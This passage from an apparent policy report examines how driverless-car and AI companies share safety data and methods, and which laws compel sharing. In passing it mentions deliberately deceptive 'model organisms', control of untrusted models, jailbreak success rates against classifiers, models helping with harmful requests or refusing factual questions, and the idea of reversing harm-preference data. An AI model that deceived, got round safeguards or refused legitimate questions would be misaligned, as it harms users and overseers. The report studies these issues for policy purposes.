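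The second scheme is the common pool, which every company would have to join before deploying driverless cars. Krompier would divide the access fees according to how much data each company contributed. The Chicago Policy Review summary also counts how much other companies use that data, which changes who gains. Suppose three companies each pay $10 million, making a fund of $30 million.

| | A | B | C |
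|---|---|---|---|
| Units contributed | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Royalty, by volume | $18m | $9m | $3m |
| Gain or loss after the fee | +$8m | −$1m | −$7m |
| Gain or loss if royalties depend only on use | +$5m | $0 | −$5m |
| Gain or loss by volume, if C adds 50 units of padding | +$2m | −$4m | +$2m |

With royalties by volume, C in effect pays $7 million and B pays $1 million, all to A. C gets access to 90 new units and A to 40. In the row for use, the others are assumed to use 30 of A's units, 20 of B's and all 10 of C's. C does better in that row because its few recordings are all useful.

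Companies can profit from padding when royalties depend on volume. If C uploads 50 units of uneventful driving, its share of the fund rises from 10% to 40% and it gains $9 million at the others' expense. It would do this whenever the extra driving cost less than $9 million. Even an honest company has little reason to contribute its best work. If a recording of a rare crash costs $1 million to find and label, it still earns the same $300,000 as a unit of uneventful driving, so the company would do better to record more uneventful driving.

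Royalties based on use would not reward companies for padding their contributions with data nobody wants, but companies could manipulate them too. Two companies could repeatedly download each other's data to take money from the third. A company would also have a reason to hide its use of a rival's data, because recording it would increase the rival's share of the fund. Royalties based on use might also pay less for a recording that every company uses once to fix a deadly fault than for a map they consult every day.

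Krompier worries that small companies in a pool would have little reason to collect more data. Royalties based on volume give the leader even less reason, because the fund is fixed and the leader already receives most of it. One more unit of data would raise A's royalty by about $120,000 and C's by about $270,000. An administrator could avoid this problem by charging each company for the data it uses instead of dividing a fixed sum, but then companies would use less data.

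### Sharing as a condition of road tests

Goedicke and colleagues (2024) argue that companies should have to share what they learn during road tests. Tests on public roads endanger people who never agreed to take part, which is a good reason to ask companies for something in return. Without sharing, several companies may each discover the same fault only after injuring someone.

Sharing would help most with rare faults. At the rate Cruise estimated for its own collision, a company that had driven five million miles would probably have had no such collisions. Ten such companies would expect between 0.5 and 5 in total if all their cars had the same fault.

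Permits also make the duty to share simple to enforce, since the government can refuse one to a company that won't share. This condition would work better nationally than state by state. Krompier found that states had struggled to pass thorough reporting laws because they wanted to attract innovative companies, and a company could move its tests to a state that required less.

Free riding is a serious objection, because a company could drive very little and wait for its rivals' data. The obvious remedy is to make companies pay for the data, as they already do when they rely on each other's test results for pesticides and chemicals. But nobody has tried either of Krompier's schemes on driverless cars, and the example shows why it is important to measure the value of data rather than their volume.

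Companies could also lose the lead that helps them raise money for more testing. The interviews are good evidence that people in the industry fear this. However, interviewees at different companies each thought their own was ahead in something, such as labelling, simulation or choosing what to record. If they were right, each company could also learn from the others. A company that is ahead in one area and behind in another would then lose less from an exchange than from giving its data away.

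Krompier's remedy is to end the duty once driverless cars have reached an acceptably low accident rate, which would give companies a reason to reach that rate faster. That incentive seems weak because the rate would depend on every company's cars. A company that paid for a big improvement would end the duty only slightly sooner, for its rivals as well as itself.

One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, which would let it learn from rivals' data without seeing that data. Each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own recordings and shares only the changes to the model. The interviewee said this had improved medical algorithms by 30% to 40%, but that figure is second-hand and comes from another industry. The companies would still have to agree on a model that worked with all their cars.

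Universities could act as go-betweens. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, who would improve the company's reputation without competing with it. Krompier mentions that Toyota, Jaguar Land Rover and the insurer Liberty Mutual voluntarily contributed data to a consortium at MIT. Companies that volunteer data may still withhold their most embarrassing recordings.

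Privacy is easier to deal with, though not as easy as the interviewees suggested. Krompier would remove anything that someone could reasonably link to a passenger. Companies already blur faces, so they can do part of this. But a serious crash often appears in the local news, and anyone who knows the time and place could identify the victim despite the blurring.

Raw recordings may also be of little use to a company whose cars have different sensors. A camera on the roof films a pedestrian from a different angle than one behind the windscreen, and some cars lack lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Companies could share scenarios instead, as the World Economic Forum proposed. For the Cruise collision, a scenario would include the layout of the road, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position before and after the impact. A rival could recreate the collision in its own simulator,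 calculate what its sensors would have detected, and test whether its software would keep the car still after the impact.

Sandhaus and colleagues favour this approach because it would hide each company's models, but it would still reveal which situations a company considers dangerous, and often where its cars had failed. Krompier suggests removing companies' names from shared data and combining them. That would help, but if only one company tests in snow, its rivals will know who contributed the snowy scenarios.

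Researchers have reconstructed crashes in simulators from police reports, so the method is technically possible. Sandhaus and colleagues did not test whether companies would agree to it, or whether their cars would crash less as a result. The method should work best for mistakes in deciding what to do, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a person under it, and less well for mistakes in perception. A scenario for Joshua Brown's crash could specify that a white trailer was crossing the road under a bright sky, but a simulator might show the trailer more clearly than Tesla's sensors recorded it. A rival's software could then stop in time in the simulator and still hit a real trailer. For a fault like that, rivals would probably need the original recording.

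## What AI companies publish, withhold and give away

The leading AI companies publish much of what they learn about safety, whereas driverless-car companies guard their crash data. The AI companies also give away some filters and tests, and let chosen partners use tools that would be dangerous if misused. Outsiders can count the papers and download the free tools, but they depend on a few employees' accounts to learn what the companies withhold.

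### Published research

The latest count comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute counted technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It excluded research on making models more capable and the reports that companies issue with each new model.

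| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 items. Together they published 22 in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025, and in early 2026 they were on course for 48 that year. The figures up to July 2025 come mostly from a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which the institute then extended, so part of the increase could reflect different judgements about what to include. Each item counts once, regardless of how much work it took.

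Safety research seems to have stayed more open than AI research overall. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence of a broad decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was especially steep at Google DeepMind. In the institute's count, DeepMind's safety output fell only from 13 to 11. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that Google and OpenAI were revealing very little about their most advanced models, while Anthropic said it was still committed to publishing all its safety research.

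In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, using the companies' websites and a public preprint archive. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 topics. Of the papers, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. Another 13% were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 11% were about tests for dangerous capabilities. Only one paper was about "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned so they can test safety techniques on them. None was about how to control a model that its developer does not trust, or about the risks of many AI systems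 interacting.

Delaney and colleagues attributed this pattern to what companies gain from researching each topic. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its models more useful. Human feedback does at least two of these, since it makes chatbots more polite and more helpful. They predicted that work on model organisms, interacting AI systems and models that are safe by design might progress slowly unless governments or charities paid for it.

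That prediction now looks too pessimistic for research on model organisms, since staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI supervise outside researchers who study them. Companies post much of this work on their own websites rather than publishing it at academic conferences, so conference papers understate how much is done. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 on safety but only five on model organisms.

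The conference count also shows that much safety research now happens outside AI companies. The three conferences had 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder known for safety work, including the AI companies. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had such a link. University researchers can therefore supply many ideas even if companies have no duty to share, but they cannot easily test those ideas on a company's unreleased models.

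### Free tools and joint tests

Several companies release working software as well as papers. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, and Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, are models that flag dangerous content in users' requests or chatbots' answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) checks text against whatever written rules the user supplies. Anthropic's Petri, also from 2025, is a testing tool in which one AI model plays the user in invented situations and another scores the resulting conversations for deception and other bad behaviour.

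Companies give up little by releasing tools like these. Meta and Google were also giving away open-weight models, which businesses adopt more readily if a free filter comes with them. If a rival uses Petri to find faults in its chatbot, Anthropic may lose a few customers, but Anthropic also benefits when other companies' engineers improve the tool.

The companies are more careful with the filters that protect their strongest models. In early 2025, Anthropic published a description of its constitutional classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with weapons. In its tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% and required about 24% more computing. Anthropic explained how it generated the training examples but did not release the examples or the finished classifiers. Releasing them would have let attackers practise against the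 classifiers and saved competitors a lot of work, so Anthropic may have withheld them for safety or commercial reasons.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Each company learned about faults that its own tests might have missed, and neither had to hand over its models' weights or training methods.

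Some companies also pay outsiders to do safety research. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has promised $7.5 million to a fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind's own fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic pays research fellows for four months at a time. The Future of Life Institute found no formal mentoring or grants for outside safety researchers at the other six companies it assessed. However, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral release their models' weights, so anyone can examine the models' inner workings or retrain them. Three of those four have no entries in the count of published research, so a ranking based only on papers understates what they contribute.

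### Project Glasswing

A tool that finds security flaws can help defenders repair software or help criminals break into it, so its owner may not want to give it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview and instead gave access to about 50 organisations. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the first organisations to get access. It also lists Google, a direct competitor in AI, but not OpenAI.

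Anthropic covered the first $100 million of use, or roughly $2 million per organisation. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A scan in which the model read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. In the terms used for other technologies, this was a voluntary licence with a free trial. Partners could use the model but did not receive its weights.

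Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported what it found to the people who maintain them. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), the serious flaws in those projects had reached these stages:

| Flaws of high or critical severity | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
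| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Most of the model's findings that people checked were real flaws, but maintainers had fixed only 14% of those reported to them. Many reports were only a few weeks old, so the share has probably risen since. Even so, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Companies using a public Anthropic model to scan their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they had engineers to do the work and didn't have to go through volunteers. As with OpenSSL, a free warning is of limited use to a project that lacks people to act on it.

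Anthropic gave maintainers reports for free and let customers' security teams request the instructions and programs that partners had used to run the model, but it kept access to the model itself restricted. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

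In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described products that run the model in the background and give customers only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Because customers cannot instruct the model directly, they have more trouble using it to plan an attack. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. In October, it moved the Glasswing members into one of three levels of a wider access programme.

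Fear of misuse explains most of this better than a commercial motive. A company that cared only about revenue could have sold the model to everyone in April. But the project also suited Anthropic's business, because free credits introduced large organisations to a product they would later pay for. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value if it charges more for the model than it spends running it.

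Glasswing is a less helpful guide to sharing methods such as a better way to train honest models. Wider access to Mythos could have helped attackers, whereas most training methods cannot be used to break into computers. For the few safety tools that are dangerous in themselves, the case suggests that a regulator could require the owner to share the results, such as repairs, but not the tool itself.

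### Patents and paid licences

OpenAI had patents by 2024. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reports that the company had spent two years filing applications that covered the main uses of ChatGPT but described its training methods only broadly. It is harder to tell whether the leading laboratories have also applied for patents on safety training, because patent offices usually keep applications confidential for 18 months. Anything filed since the middle of 2025 may still be unpublished.

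In October 2024, OpenAI promised not to use its patents aggressively. According to *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI will use them only for defence, as long as the other party does not make or threaten a claim against it, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". Patent lawyers at MBHB considered these exceptions very broad in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024). In *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge*, Crouch (2024) compared OpenAI's promise with Tesla's vague 2014 pledge and suspected that OpenAI's might be mainly public relations.

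The wording matters most for the companies that would benefit from a safety method. The pledge does not say that the claim has to be about patents, so on a literal reading xAI, which sued OpenAI over other matters in 2024, has lost any protection. A competitor might also "harm" OpenAI just by taking its customers, although a court might not read the word that way. Judges have little experience with such promises. According to *OpenAI's patent pledge*, the first court to analyse one was the UK High Court, in the dispute between Moderna and Pfizer over Moderna's vaccine patent pledge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) quoted lawyers who thought OpenAI might be preparing to defend itself against lawsuits, including some from firms that exist mainly to enforce patents.

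There is no well-known case of one AI laboratory paying another to license a safety method. Such contracts could be private, but few are likely to exist, because infringement is hard to detect, competitors are reluctant to slow their models, and a laboratory cannot charge for a method it has published without patenting it. Companies do sell safety to their customers without revealing the method, as when Microsoft charges for a service that filters harmful text.

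### What the companies hold back

Publication counts leave out work that a company decided not to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, written in 2025 by a participant in the MATS training programme for safety researchers, collects what current and former employees have said about such work. The writer questioned a few people and took the rest from public posts and press reports. These are anecdotes, and people willing to talk may have had unusual experiences.

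People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that many people there worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that most of the safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that it published most of its research relevant to human extinction. But Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance when trying to publish work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it had become harder to get approval, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

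French-Owen and Gao could both be right. Their accounts fit the prediction that companies will withhold methods that prevent everyday failures but share those that prevent only catastrophes. The accounts would fit equally well if OpenAI's engineers had simply not written up routine improvements to their filters, or had not wanted attackers to know how the filters worked.

The evidence of a commercial motive is stronger at Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. A commercial motive explains a fixed delay better than fear of misuse does, because six months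 is a useful head start over a competitor, but a way round a model's safeguards stays dangerous until someone closes it. The rule was about generative AI in general, and the company has not said how many safety papers it has delayed.

One prominent Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the value of a paper against the work of writing it.

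The essay's author thinks that innocent reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. Publishing takes effort and could help attackers, and an early result might cause a false alarm. A risk specific to AI is that companies train models on internet text, so a model trained on many papers about deceptive AI might learn to deceive. The risks vary by topic. Delaney and colleagues saw little problem with publishing interpretability research, but thought some work on resisting attacks was safer unpublished.

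What companies tell each other in private can help separate these motives. Fear of attackers is a poor reason to hide a method from a competitor's safety team that can keep a secret, and a private briefing takes less effort than a paper. If a company won't share a method even in confidence, its reasons are more likely to be commercial or legal.

### What competitors tell each other

The main channel for such briefings is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the four companies signed an agreement to share information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". They are concerned about capabilities such as a model's ability to act by itself for long periods.

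*On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the public description of the agreement does not mention ways of preventing these dangers, such as alignment techniques, so the agreement seems to cover only warnings. We would expect this if companies share warnings to avoid an accident that would hurt them all, but see prevention methods as assets. However, the companies have not published the full agreement, and outsiders don't know whether it is binding, what happens to a member that stays silent, or what anyone has shared under it.

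A second arrangement became public on 15 September 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters the three companies had been working together on AI safety for several weeks. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Lehane compared the work to airlines cooperating on safety and said OpenAI did not think it needed an exemption from competition law. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

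Lehane's statement showed that the companies were talking, but not what they were sharing. They might have been exchanging training methods, test results or reports of dangerous behaviour, or discussing how fast to build new models. A shared training method could make every company's models safer. An agreement on pace might reduce the danger of rushing, but it could also protect the three companies from competition. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quoted Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, calling the leading companies' proposals "a cartel by another name". Gomez has an interest in saying so because he competes with them, but the American carmakers' smog agreement of 1955 shows that the worry is reasonable.

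Without revealing any secrets, the companies could publish a list of the subjects they discuss, the kinds of material they exchange and the number of times each company has contributed. They could also say whether smaller developers may receive the same methods, which would matter more to Cohere than a promise of good intentions.

### From safety method to product

A remedy may also improve a competitor's product, which gives companies another reason to share warnings more freely than remedies. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it as a solution to a safety problem. Engineers often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, and a system with a badly written goal can do harm. The researchers had people show what they wanted by choosing between examples, and used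 about 900 such choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

With a chatbot, the method usually works like this:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time.
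3. The engineers train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. They subtract points if its answers drift too far from how it wrote before, because otherwise it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to answers from its ordinary GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained by much the same method, followed that November. Competitors adopted RLHF, and it became a standard step in making a chatbot. It is still disputed whether this sped up AI development. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler techniques would have made chatbots nearly as useful, and that the research therefore had not made much difference to the industry's pace.

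A duty to share safety methods would have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The same program can make a chatbot more cautious or more useful, depending on whether engineers ask people which answer is less harmful or which is more helpful. A regulator therefore could not have ordered OpenAI to share only the safety part, and sharing the method would have helped competitors make their products better as well as safer.

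The data are easier to separate. In 2022, Anthropic released a dataset of people's choices between AI answers, and it had collected the choices about harm separately from those about helpfulness. A duty to share only the data about harm would give away less commercial value, but it would carry a different risk, because someone could reverse every choice and train a model to prefer the harmful answer.

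Publishing RLHF did not stop OpenAI from profiting from it. The method had been public for five years when ChatGPT appeared, and DeepMind, which Google owned, had helped to invent it. Google was free to use the method but did not open a competing chatbot to the public until March 2023. OpenAI's lead came from its decision to launch, and from data and practical experience that its papers did not contain. Being forced to share that data and experience would have threatened its lead much more than publishing the method did.

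### Whether free release reduces safety spending

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether giving safety methods away has made them spend less on finding new ones. The number of publications has risen, which is evidence against a collapse in safety research, but spending may have grown more slowly than it would have if the companies had kept their methods secret. The companies also choose what to release, and they probably release the methods they lose least by sharing, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law requiring them to share the rest.

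The share of a company's publications that concern safety does not show how much the company spends on safety. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, used an AI model to classify three companies' posts and papers by title, and found that safety made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's publications. A reader replied that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its safety research. Another pointed out that the companies rarely publish their work on making language models more capable, so the published share cannot show how they divide their effort.

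Promises about resources are not reliable either. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very capable AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

Free release could increase spending. Delaney and colleagues expected a reputation for safety to help a company attract talented staff and customers. A company that published nothing might have to pay researchers more, or lose them to a company that let them build a record of published work.

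Free riding may be the larger problem among companies that use the results. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's count had published no safety research of the kind it tracks, though they could read everything the others had released. They may have been free riding, but they may also have had little interest in safety research, or done some and kept it private.

To test whether free release discourages safety research or encourages free riding, an auditor would need each company's quarterly spending on staff and computing power for each safety topic over several years, as well as when the company released each result and which competitors used it. The auditor could then compare spending before and after a change in publication rules. If free release discourages research, Google DeepMind should have moved people into the topics covered by its six-month delay, because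 it could keep those results to itself for longer. If free release also encourages free riding, competitors should have hired more people in those topics once the papers stopped arriving promptly.

The first comparison is flawed because Google DeepMind presumably delayed papers on the topics it already considered most valuable, and would have spent more on those anyway. This problem affects the second comparison less, but competitors may have valued the same topics. Phasing in a sharing duty for randomly chosen kinds of method, as described earlier, would be a cleaner test.

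Total spending could also fall just because companies stopped duplicating each other's work, so the auditor would need to measure harmful answers or accidents as well as spending.

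## Laws that compel, permit or forbid sharing

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which safety methods to share. Makers of pollution controls, pesticides and industrial chemicals have less choice, because American and European laws can require them to let competitors use their patents or test results, usually for a price. Competition law can instead deter companies from sharing methods they would like to share.

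### Patents on pollution controls

Under the US Clean Air Amendments of 1970, a company that patented the only device to meet the new emissions limits might have shut its competitors out of the market. Congress therefore provided for a compulsory licence. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7608*, it is available only if:

- a company needs the patent to meet the Act's limits for new vehicles, industrial plants or hazardous pollutants;
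- the owner uses the patent commercially or intends to, and the company cannot reasonably get permission;
- there is no reasonable alternative way to comply;
- refusing a licence might substantially reduce competition or help create a monopoly.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must first apply to the Attorney General, who may then take the case to a federal court. After a hearing, the court can order a licence on "such reasonable terms and conditions" (quoted by PocketLaw) as it chooses. The law sets no formula for the royalty.

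The EPA's procedures, reproduced in eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994), let a company petition the agency to apply for a mandatory patent licence. According to J. J. Keller (2022), the company must also show that it made reasonable efforts to get a licence on similar terms, and each application can cover only one patent. Such a rule would have been little help to a saw manufacturer facing SawStop's more than 100 patents.

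No court appears ever to have ordered a licence under this provision. Patent owners may have licensed willingly because they knew a court could force them to. Or hardly anyone may have met the conditions, since the law did not prescribe a device and there was usually another way to comply. The provision probably did little to discourage research, because inventors had no particular reason to expect an order. But because it has not been used, nobody knows what royalty a court would set.

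If an AI law copied this provision, it would cover few safety methods, because the provision applies only to patents, and companies keep much of what they know as trade secrets.

### Paying to use a competitor's pesticide tests

US pesticide law covers information that nobody has patented. As Bergeson and Hutton (2005), in *FIFRA—Chemical Testing Issues*, explain, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide must test it, and the EPA uses the results to judge its risks. A second company that wants to sell the same chemical could repeat the tests, but this would waste money and kill more animals. Congress let it rely on the first company's results instead, on these terms:

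1. For ten years after the EPA first registers the pesticide, no competitor may rely on the original tests without the owner's written permission, according to OMB.report's *7 U.S.C. 136a*. The EPA can add up to three years if the owner registers the pesticide for minor uses, such as crops grown on a small scale.
2. For 15 years after the owner submits a test, a competitor that may rely on it must first offer to pay. The official text on govinfo requires proof that the owner received the offer.
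3. If the companies have not agreed on a price after 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration.
4. After the 15 years, competitors can rely on the test for free.

Suppose a company submits its tests in 2020 and the EPA registers the pesticide in 2022. Until 2032, competitors need the company's permission to rely on the tests. From then until 2035 they only have to pay a fee, and after that they can rely on the tests for free.

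The competitor must make its offer before the EPA considers its application, but the EPA does not wait for the companies to agree on a price, so the owner cannot keep a competitor off the market by haggling. A competitor that breaks the rules may lose its registration, according to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021), and an owner that refuses to take part in arbitration loses its right to payment.

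The law does not specify whether arbitrators should base the price on the cost of the tests or on their value to the competitor. In 1983, arbitrators ordered the chemical company PPG to pay its competitor Stauffer about $1.5 million plus a royalty on later sales. The royalty gave Stauffer a share of the value of PPG's access to the market, as well as part of the cost of the tests. By 1986 arbitrators had decided only one other case, and the standard was still unsettled.

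### Sharing the cost of chemical tests in Europe

The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, requires a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical each year to register it, normally in a joint application with other companies that handle the same chemical. Companies may not repeat tests on vertebrate animals if results already exist, so they have to share those results.

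The companies must try to divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and each pays only for the data it needs. If negotiations fail, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer rely on the data, and the owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court. Rules adopted in 2016 require companies to itemise their costs and agree on how to refund earlier participants when others join. For example, suppose five companies have each paid €60,000 for a €300,000 test. If a sixth joins, its equal share is €50,000, and each of the first five gets €10,000 back.

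| | Clean Air Act | US pesticide law | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors can use | A patent | Test results | Test results |
| Protection before paid use | None fixed | Usually 10 years for a new pesticide | None |
| Who settles a dispute over price | Federal court | Arbitrator | Chemicals agency, then national courts |
| Basis of the price | "Reasonable" terms | Not specified | Share of the cost |
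| When free use begins | When the patent expires | 15 years after submission | 12 years after submission |

A payment based on the owner's costs is easier to check than one based on value, because the owner can produce invoices. But it doesn't compensate the owner for failed projects or for customers lost to a competitor. This matters little for a routine toxicity test, which the owner had to run anyway and which rarely attracts customers. It would matter much more for a filter that made one chatbot safer than the rest.

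REACH also lets a company submit some information separately if submitting it jointly would reveal commercially sensitive information and cause the company substantial harm. Many AI companies would probably claim such an exception, so a regulator that copied it would need a way to check their claims.

### Trade secrets as property

Monsanto, a pesticide maker, argued that the American system allowed too much sharing. It had spent more than $23.6 million on test data, and the EPA could now use that data to approve competitors' products and disclose some of the data to the public. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment.

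In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under this clause if state law recognises them as such. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
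| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Possible taking, if arbitration paid too little |
| After September 1978 | Use and disclosure on terms set out in advance | No taking |

The Court let the EPA use all of the data. If the agency had taken Monsanto's property, the company's remedy was to claim money from the government. In a separate case in 1985, the Court also upheld binding arbitration over the price.

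A legislature that wants AI companies to share future safety methods could therefore announce the terms in advance and make sharing a condition of permission to sell. Its legal position would be weaker if it ordered companies to hand over secrets that officials had already promised to protect.

Even advance notice may not protect a disclosure law from a takings claim. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The court found a taking even though the tobacco companies knew the terms before they submitted any information. An AI company could make the same argument against a law that let the government publish its training methods, although a court might give more weight to the public interest in preventing a catastrophe.

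### What AI rules require

The main AI safety rules and pledges in force by late 2026 call for companies to report on their own safety work or have someone check it. None requires a company to share a safety method with a competitor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report. Under the code, these developers send regulators a safety plan and a report on each model, and usually have outsiders evaluate the model too. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code's introductory principles recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but don't require it.

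California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer California laws create systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

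On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers, in which each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has independent board members oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page document "deliberately light-touch".

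The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not sign this one.

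| | Reports | Audits or outside tests | Alerts | Safety methods for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | To regulators | Usually required | To regulators | Encouraged |
| SB 53 | To the public and the state | Not required | To the state | Not required |
| White House accord | To the company's own board | Required | None | None |
| Paris Call | None reported | "Where appropriate" | Shared among signers | None reported |

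Some knowledge may still spread indirectly. A published safety plan can reveal that a company uses a certain safeguard, though rarely how to build it. An auditor who works for several developers will see which safeguards succeed, but has probably promised each client confidentiality. A regulator could let auditors publish combined findings, such as how many clients use a safeguard and how often it fails, without naming any company. This would reveal less than sharing the method itself, but a weak developer could still learn what to try.

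### Sharing techniques and agreeing to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

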